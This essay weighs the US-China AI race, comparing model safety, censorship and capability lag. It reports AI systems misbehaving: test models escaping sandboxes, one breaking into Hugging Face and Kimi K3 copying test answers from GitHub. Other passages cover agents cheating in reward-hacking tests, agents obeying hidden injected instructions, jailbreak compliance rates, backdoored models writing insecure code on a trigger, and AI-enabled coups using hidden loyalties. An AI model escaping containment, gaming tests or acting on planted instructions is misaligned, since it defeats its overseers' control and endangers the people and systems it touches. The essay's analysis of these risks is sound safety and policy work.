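If *D* is the difference in value between a controlled American superintelligence and a controlled Chinese one, and *p* is the probability that control fails whoever builds it, the expected benefit of having America build it is (1 − *p*) × *D*. The argument about regimes therefore keeps nine-tenths of its weight when *p* is 10 per cent, half when it is 50 per cent, and a tenth when it is 90 per cent.

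The builder's nationality is completely irrelevant only if loss of control is certain. Even if the chance of losing control is 90 per cent, a person who could choose the builder and change nothing else should choose the country they trust more.

But governments can change other things, including *p* itself. To see how much that matters, we can score a controlled American superintelligence at 100, a controlled Chinese one at 60 and loss of control at 0. These numbers are invented, and readers can replace the 60 with their own. We can also suppose that America has a 70 per cent chance of being first if it takes its time and 90 per cent if it races.

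| *p* without a race | Benefit of an American builder over a Chinese one | Racing is worth it only if it keeps *p* below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 points | 17.5% |
| 50% | 20 points | 54.2% |
| 90% | 4 points | 90.8% |

In the middle row, a controlled system is worth 88 points on average without a race (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 60), and a 50 per cent chance of keeping control reduces that to 44. With a race, a controlled system is worth 96 on average. Racing is therefore better only if 96 × (1 − *p*) is more than 44, or *p* is below about 54 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of losing control without a race at 10 per cent can accept an increase of 7.5 percentage points from racing, while someone who puts it at 90 per cent can accept less than one.

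The result depends heavily on how bad Chinese control is assumed to be. If it scores zero, the same as extinction, the three limits rise to about 30, 61 and 92 per cent. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning about this thinking from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. The three men recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Wang now runs AI at Meta, which is trying to build superintelligence. In November 2026 he warned that humanity could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

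The table also gives both countries the same chance of losing control, which may be wrong. If an American lab had a 90 per cent chance of losing control, a Chinese lab with an 80 per cent chance would be the better builder, even on the table's scores. If the American lab's chance were 10 per cent, a Chinese lab would not be preferable even if it had no chance of losing control. So the higher someone's estimate of *p*, the more they should care about how careful a developer is rather than which country it is in.

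Nobody can measure *p*, and the published guesses cover nearly the whole range. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, as giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the risk above 50 per cent. MIRI's own research leaders put it above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. These are estimates of extinction, and people could lose control of AI without all dying. Hinton's 10 per cent also allows for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence in those 20 years. Both points suggest that his *p* should be somewhat higher than 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, though people might still be able to stop such a system.

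The calculation also helps answer a complaint about Amodei. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because AI will be so powerful, but he also fears that AI so powerful could escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that America would still be in charge of it. The two fears are consistent if *p* is somewhere in the middle. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent has good reason to worry about both, and to want a slower pace as well as a lead. Someone who puts it at 90 per cent has little reason to worry about the lead.

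### A seizure of power at home

A controlled American superintelligence would in practice serve whoever gave it instructions, but its score of 100 is based on the assumption that it would serve Americans in general.

Like repression, a coup normally depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. Forethought's research on AI-enabled coups argues that AI could do much of their work, and describes three ways in which a small group might exploit that:

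- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, even when the orders are illegal.
- Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would remain there when the army or the civil service adopted it.
- A few people could have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

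Anyone who believes AI would free the CCP from depending on human enforcers has to explain why it would not do the same for an American president or the head of a company. The evidence for both claims is equally thin, because no one has yet carried out a coup using AI instead of soldiers.

A race would make some of these routes easier. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Such a programme would give only a few people access to the best models and keep everyone else, including most of Congress, from knowing what the models could do. Katzke and Futerman count damage to liberal democracy among the main risks of racing, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators in the United States.

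Spreading the technology more widely would not remove the danger, however. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post about Anthropic's hacking model, predicts that similar abilities will reach other companies and eventually open-weight models. A small group would then need fewer people and less expertise to disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at a critical moment, and might not need overwhelming force to take power. Limiting the best models to a few people may tempt them to use the models against everyone else, but making the models widely available would also give them to people plotting a coup.

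The plotters of a coup might also not end up in charge. One participant in the online discussion of Forethought's report pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to take power for them, and could not easily use people to restrain those systems. A misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could then take power for itself.

All this reduces the value of an American victory. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a small group would seize control of an American superintelligence, and this would be as bad as Chinese control, the benefit of an American builder falls by a fifth in every row of the table, from 36, 20 and 4 points to about 29, 16 and 3. The benefit would disappear only if such a seizure were certain.

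### What courts and newspapers would change

People who fear Chinese leadership can accept that Americans might abuse AI and still say that the two countries are very different, because a small group already holds power in China and would have to seize it in the United States. An American president faces elections, courts that can rule against the government, state governments with their own powers, and reporters who publish leaks. The Party faces none of these in comparable form.

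How much protection democracy offers depends partly on timing. Readers of *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argued about whether to compare the two states or their current governments. One reader expected the next American administration to be better than Trump's and would trust the heads of AI companies more than the CCP. Another thought it naive to expect democracy itself to be in control. If superintelligence arrived midway through a presidential term, the sitting president would have it, and people who reach high office tend to like power. Elections protect well against a bad president only if the president still needs to win the next one.

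The fear that a regime could become permanent is a better reply. A perfectly controllable superintelligence could still serve terrible values indefinitely. Dictators die, and their successors sometimes change course, as China's did after Mao. A system that enforced the founder's wishes for ever would prevent such a change. Progress on safety also strengthens the argument about regimes, because if researchers cut *p* from 50 per cent to 10, the builder's identity matters nearly twice as much.

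Free institutions might also lower *p*. OpenAI publicly admitted that its agent had broken into other companies' systems, reporters questioned the president about it, and more than 1,100 scientists and senior staff at AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow development. *China won't win the AI race* argues that a Chinese employee who discovered a dangerous system would have to report it privately to the Party, because going public would probably bring punishment. Such reporting can fail when officials would rather hide a problem than be blamed for it, as happened at Chernobyl.

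Yet the same author suspects that China might be quicker than the United States to stop a rogue AI, because the ruling party's deplorable obsession with keeping power gives it every motive to treat a superintelligence as a rival and to put officials inside the labs to watch for one. American voters have repeatedly told pollsters that they distrust AI, but when the post appeared, Congress had passed none of the several bills it had considered that might have made AI safer.

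## Whether Chinese models are less safe and more under state control

Even if a developer's care matters more than its nationality, its nationality might still indicate how careful it is. Critics of Chinese AI believe it does, and say that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. They also say that the Chinese state has some control over the models themselves.

These critics worry about several faults, and a model can have one without the others. It may help a user attack somebody. It may promote the Party's views or refuse to discuss what the Party dislikes. Or it may break its instructions when nobody has asked it to. DeepSeek's R1-0528 had the first two faults. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that it was the most heavily censored of the Chinese models it had tested, yet would help with almost anything malicious after a little trickery.

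### Refusing dangerous requests

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording or disguising such a request so that the model helps anyway.

CAISI's main comparison, published in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The most secure of the three DeepSeek models, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own website or app. People who use those may get a somewhat safer product.

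The result was useful to the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of. The Trump administration wants other countries to buy American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the findings as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". An agency in this position might prefer tests that favor American models, but a gap of 94 to 8 is too wide for the choice of tests to fully explain, and testers outside the US government have found weak safeguards in newer Chinese models.

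The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Dual-use work could serve medicine or a weapons programme, so a model that refused every such task would be useless to many honest biologists, but refusing none is still a bad sign. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, cites an independent assessment from April 2026 which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests far more often than American frontier models did.

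In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's next major model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how testers asked Kimi K3 to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software, and to attack a simulated company network. K3 was less capable at hacking than the best American models, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying either task. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on for ordinary users, to measure those models' full capabilities. The test shows that K3's safeguards against hacking are poor, but it does not measure how much better the American ones are.

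Some Chinese models often refuse at first but comply after repeated attempts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models 144 requests related to authoritarian politics. Whenever a model refused, an automated program tried up to 64 other ways of getting the same help. The Chinese models eventually complied with 74.5 per cent of the requests they had first refused in English. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also refused often at first, but were much less likely to comply later. These figures are preliminary, but they suggest that counting refusals of plain requests can make a model look safer than it is.

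An outsider can also try to take over an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by itself with email, a web browser and other software, by hiding instructions in something it will read, such as a web page. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions as those running on American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

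By December 2026, vulnerability to manipulation no longer looked like a particularly Chinese weakness. That month Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker of its safety tests. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that hidden instructions succeeded against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7 per cent of the time. The rate was only 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but the worst performer, at 94.3 per cent, was an open-weight model from Nvidia, the American chipmaker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the divide as one between open and closed models, with the open ones generally easier to manipulate. Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, so it is very unlikely to have designed them to make Nvidia look bad.

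American companies also differ enormously from one another. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in a field such as biology or hacking. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tested four American models in July 2026:

| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak |
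|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | more than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | more than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 |

Getting past Grok's safeguards on hacking alone cost $24. FAR.AI says every weakness it found was to a known type of attack for which defences already exist, so Google and xAI could have done better with methods their competitors were using.

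All four American models in CAISI's comparison came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models held up in FAR.AI's test. DeepSeek would probably have looked less unusual next to Grok, but FAR.AI did not test a Chinese model, so its results don't allow a direct comparison. The evidence so far shows that several Chinese models have weaker misuse safeguards than models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that their safeguards are weaker than those of American models in general.

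### What changes when anyone can download the model

A closed model has at least two layers of protection. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, and also runs filters and monitors that check what users send and what the model sends back. Downloaded weights come without the filters and monitors, and retraining can remove the refusals. This applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's open models as much as to Kimi K3.

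In practice, though, Chinese companies publish far more of the large open-weight models. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. They looked at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, and found fifteen in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere. A person looking for a powerful model with removable safeguards will therefore mostly find Chinese ones.

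This difference comes from a business decision that companies can change. In May 2026 Anthropic observed that Chinese labs seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, but two months later Moonshot announced K3 as an open-weight model. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, it could put filters around its models as American companies do.

### Binding rules, mostly about content

Jernite and colleagues contrast the Chinese government, which adapts its laws to new technology in advance, with the US government, which relies on voluntary commitments from companies and on lawsuits after something has gone wrong. At the national level, therefore, a Chinese AI company faces more binding rules than an American one. This seems inconsistent with the weak safeguards that testers keep finding in Chinese models.

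Part of the explanation is the purpose of China's 2023 rules for generative AI. Liu and colleagues describe them as requiring companies to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. A company could meet those requirements with a model that still writes malware on request. The rules also cover services offered to the public in China, not a copy of the model's weights that someone runs in Brazil.

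According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. This is the most widely quoted figure on Chinese safety practice, but it is more than a year old and counts only published results. Labs may run tests without releasing the results, and Anthropic gives no matching count for American labs. Still, the lack of published results from ten of the 13 labs is a real weakness, because outsiders can't check tests they haven't seen.

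Some Chinese research is closer to the concerns of American safety researchers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. It also examines how agents may go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools without supervision, and proposes ways to measure and reduce the risks. Such work is not needed to censor a chatbot, and it shows that some Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously, as Anthropic also acknowledges. But one laboratory's report is poor evidence of what Moonshot or DeepSeek do before releasing a model.

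### What the models will not discuss

Political control is easier to test, because researchers can ask the same question about China and about somewhere else. Liu and colleagues did this with 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the percentage of requests the models refused in English.

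| Setting of the request | Four Chinese models | Four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers substituted Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. The American models also gave more cautious answers about China than about other places, but the difference was much smaller.

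The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people (about 60 per cent) more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (about 33 per cent). They even refused to help organise people in support of the government (54 per cent) more often than they refused to help criticise it (42 per cent). Earlier research on the Chinese internet similarly found that censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that might bring people together. General caution about politics would probably not produce this pattern in a model.

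Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused this. The models may have learned it from training data that included state media, or their developers may have been more cautious than the law required. Such caution would help explain why the models refused so much harmless criticism. Three of the models often refused to help write such criticism even though, when the researchers asked them to classify it in Chinese, they correctly labelled it as not organising anyone 95 per cent of the time.

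The restrictions take a different form in Chinese. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was 42 percentage points smaller than in English. But in 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English, the models dodged the request by sending the user to official channels or adding so many qualifications that the answer was of little use. Counting only refusals would therefore underestimate the restrictions in Chinese.

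CAISI has also measured how often models repeat the Party line. According to the security news site iHLS, it used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, and DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as the American models did. In a later test, reported in December 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This is a small problem for a business in Mexico City, but a more serious one for Chinese speakers abroad, who may use such a model to read about things that newspapers in China cannot print.

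A model that avoids criticism of Beijing will not necessarily spread propaganda more readily than others. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) collected harmful claims from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. The share of responses that did not pass on the harmful claim ranged from 9 per cent for a model from the French company Mistral to 91 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. DeepSeek's models were somewhere in the middle.

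The Chinese models stood out on factually grounded claims that were critical of China. All but one complied 55 to 78 percentage points less often than they did with comparable harmless claims. The exception was GLM-5.2, the model that refused nothing in SaferAI's hacking and biology tests. Chinese developers can evidently release a model without the usual reluctance to criticise Beijing, but the lack of that reluctance does not make GLM-5.2 safe.

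Open weights also make political control harder to enforce. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions that a company adds to its own service, which affect only its customers, from those in the weights, which are in every copy of the model. But retraining can remove even the restrictions in the weights, as Perplexity did with its version of R1. Open weights let a newspaper remove a model's censorship just as they let a criminal remove its safeguards. Most users will not make such changes, so the developer's choices still affect many people.

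The difference in political control between Chinese and American models is well established, but its causes are not. The evidence concerns what the models write and refuse to write, and does not show that Beijing can send orders to a model on somebody else's computer.

### Hidden flaws and the reporting rules

A Chinese model might also sabotage its users. Businesses now use models to write much of their software, and a flaw that let an intruder in might go unnoticed for years. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write seriously insecure code if the request mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of training than a deliberate trap, but the insecure code would put users at risk either way.

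A developer could, however, deliberately train a model to misbehave only when it encounters a hidden trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code if the prompt said that the year was 2023 and code with security holes if it said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who does not know the trigger could examine such a model at length and find nothing wrong. This is a reason for caution about a Chinese model that will write software for a power station, but ordinary tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger in an American model either. Whether Chinese models are more likely to contain one is largely untested.

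Since 2021, China's vulnerability-reporting rules, which Ding considers vague, have required companies that make network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The state may therefore learn of a flaw before users can repair it.

How much Chinese state control matters to a foreign user depends on where the model runs. A company in Ohio that runs Kimi's weights on its own servers, without an outside connection, does not send its code to China. If it uses Moonshot's online service instead, its requests go to a company that must obey Chinese law, even if the model is the same. Bans on Chinese models and bans on Chinese online services therefore address different risks.

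### Cheating, escapes and loss of control

None of this evidence shows whether a Chinese model is more likely to act against its own developer's wishes. The closest thing to a comparison is Gray Swan's test of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn this in training. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it dishonestly.

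Gray Swan tested how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai had rates in double figures, as did Nvidia's. But xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, so American companies had both the best and the worst results. Whether the Chinese models look careless therefore depends on which American models they are compared with.

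Cheating also falls far short of the loss of control that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because developers can still switch off a model that fakes a test result. Gray Swan argues that cheating becomes more dangerous as the stakes rise. That seems sensible, but nobody knows how well a score in these scenarios predicts what a much more capable system would do.

The most serious incident of this kind reported in July 2026 involved American models. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model inside a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be sealed off from the outside. OpenAI had lowered the models' safeguards and told them to look for complex ways to attack. The models used a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems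 to get secret information that would help them with the test.

An early version of Anthropic's Mythos had also gone too far. A researcher asked it to try to escape from a sandbox and send a message. It did so, and then, without being asked, used several flaws in succession to gain much broader access to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for some sort of attack, but the models did not stop where the testers wanted them to.

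Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped its sandbox while the American firm Frontier Security was testing its defensive skills with software from UK AISI. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, the sandbox blocked incoming traffic but not outgoing requests. K3 used this gap to reach GitHub with ordinary tools, without hacking anyone, and copied the test answers it found there. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions similar breaches by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

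K3's escape is arguably the more worrying one, because K3 was the version that anybody could download, while the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards for testing. But K3 used access that had been left open to look up some answers, while OpenAI's models broke into a real company. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI's models were better at hacking. If so, K3's milder behaviour is no reason to trust its more capable successors.

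These incidents do not show that either country's models are more prone to loss of control, and counting them would be misleading because Chinese labs publish much less about their internal tests. American companies have published embarrassing results about their own unreleased models, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI explained it. The public heard about K3's escape because an American firm had downloaded the model and tested it.

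## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

Estimates from 2026 of how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones include "3 per cent" and "nine months". These figures can't be converted into each other, because the first is the difference between two scores on a single test and the second is partly a forecast. Most of the careful attempts to measure the lag in months put it between four and ten. Where a model falls in that range depends largely on which skills the testers chose and whether its developer could have seen the questions beforehand.

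### CAISI's eight months

DeepSeek previewed its V4 Pro model in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested the model and reported on 1 May that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only two months. CAISI thought it was closer to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

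CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in five fields. Two were not public: PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and a part of the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test that few outsiders have seen. The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models got right on each benchmark.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimate) |
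| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |

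In mathematics, V4 Pro was nearly as good as GPT-5.5 and slightly better than Opus 4.6. Most of the gap comes from three benchmarks: the hacking challenges, the abstract reasoning puzzles, and PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language.

To combine the nine results CAISI borrowed *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

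p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its chance of success p is one half. The odds of success, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). A stronger model's odds are therefore higher than a weaker model's by the same factor on every task. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

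CAISI scores models on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro solves a harder task 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 58 per cent of the time. On an easy task that V4 Pro solves 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 99 per cent of the time, and a user might never notice the difference.

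CAISI converted the gap from points to months by comparing V4 Pro with older American models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI also fitted a trend line to each country's leading models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and the American line was again about eight months ahead.

An obvious weakness of the formula is that it gives each model a single ability score across all fields. V4 Pro is close to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in abstract reasoning, so its score is a kind of average that depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to each field, and to each benchmark within a field. If we apply that rule to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 Pro fell furthest behind get half the total weight. The hacking and abstract reasoning tests get a fifth each, because each is the only test in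 its field, and PortBench gets a tenth. A university choosing a model to help with mathematics could reasonably ignore the estimated eight-month gap.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", and notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. The suspicion is fair, since the Commerce Department did use CAISI's 2025 results to promote American AI. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

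CAISI's next major test, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was more favorable to China. Published in July, it found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. CAISI would have had little reason to publish these results if it were determined to show that China was falling behind.

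The UK's AI Security Institute got similar results, according to *Import AI 465*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter (2026). In 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, the institute found that GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, just as CAISI had. It put V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, or roughly five to eight months behind. The institute concluded that the lag of leading open-weight models in hacking had shrunk from six to ten months through most of 2025 to between four and seven.

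### Epoch AI's seven months, and then four

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI works out how long ago an American model first beat the score of that day's best Chinese model. By this measure, an American model was always ahead up to the end of 2025, and the Chinese lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4.

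In its 2026 update, Epoch AI found a smaller gap, with the best open-weight models on average four months, or 8 points on its index, behind closed ones between January and late May 2026. The update compares open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons usually give similar answers, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

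The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times, using a different random sample of the benchmark results each time. If an open model beat an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch counted it as having caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

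The 8-point gap also suggests that four months is on the low side. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that a newer Epoch estimate put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, very close to the average gap since 2023. In December, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the think tank GovAI, looked back over a year of such evaluations in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and concluded that China was "always months behind" on general capability.

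The nine-month figure also comes from Tom's Hardware. The article begins with Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation slow the Chinese labs. This may well happen, but a headline saying Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months" is a forecast that readers could easily mistake for a measurement.

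### Questions that developers have already seen

Developers can train a model on the questions in a public benchmark, sometimes by accident, because the questions are widely available online. They can also adjust the training until the score goes up. Either way, the model may be better at the benchmark than at the skill it is supposed to measure.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, tried to find out how much difference this makes, using nine public benchmarks and eight whose questions are private. For each benchmark, the authors chose a series of scores, mostly 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model reached each score. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the gap was 4.3 months for any score that o1-preview was the first closed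 model to reach and R1 was the first open model to reach.

The best open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Repeating the analysis with Chinese open models alone gave almost the same results for the period since mid-2024.

This would explain much of the disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI, and GLM-5.2's coding results show the same effect within a single field. Zhipu described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent in CAISI's test, compared with 79 for the older Opus 4.6. On PortBench, which Zhipu could not have seen, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

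The private figure could be too high, however. People who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese model through another hosting service rather than send the questions to a Chinese company, and a badly configured service can make the model perform slightly worse. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems, which might have helped its own models. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro itself and still found a lag of eight months.

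The authors suspect that the gap is even larger in real work, because developers train for the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks even when they have not seen the exact questions. They call this speculation.

All these measurements are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the American model that today's best Chinese model matches. Someone worried about a particular dangerous model needs a forward-looking measurement of how long a Chinese lab will take to match it. The two will differ if progress speeds up or slows down. In July 2026 the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, extended the trend in Epoch's index and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's overall score in about March 2027. That would be eleven months after Anthropic announced it, although the backward-looking lag on the same trend was only six months.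 By the House chairmen's account, Zhipu took five months to match Mythos Preview at building cyberattack tools, which is also a forward-looking gap, but in one skill only.

### What "3 per cent" means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 per cent as of March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like chess players' Elo ratings. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

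A difference in Elo points has a definite meaning. With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win a share of pairings equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So voters would prefer Claude about 56 times in 100. This small advantage supports Stanford's view that the two models were close on this measure.

The 2.7 per cent figure, however, is meaningless, because it is 39 divided by 1,464 and the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, Claude's lead would shrink to 1.6 per cent, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to 8.4 per cent. Claude would still win 56 per cent of the time in both cases. Stanford's report applies the same calculation to May 2023, when the original GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of Vicuna-13B, a small early open-weight model, and gets a lead of 15.2 per cent. Voters would have preferred GPT-4 about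 73 per cent of the time.

Arena also tests something different from CAISI, though their points are the same size. CAISI's 460-point gap reflects the odds that a model solves a difficult task, while Arena's 39-point gap reflects the odds that a voter prefers its answer. If both models answer a simple question correctly, the voter has to choose on style. Stanford HAI itself warns that a high place on Arena may partly reflect how well a developer has adapted its model to the site.

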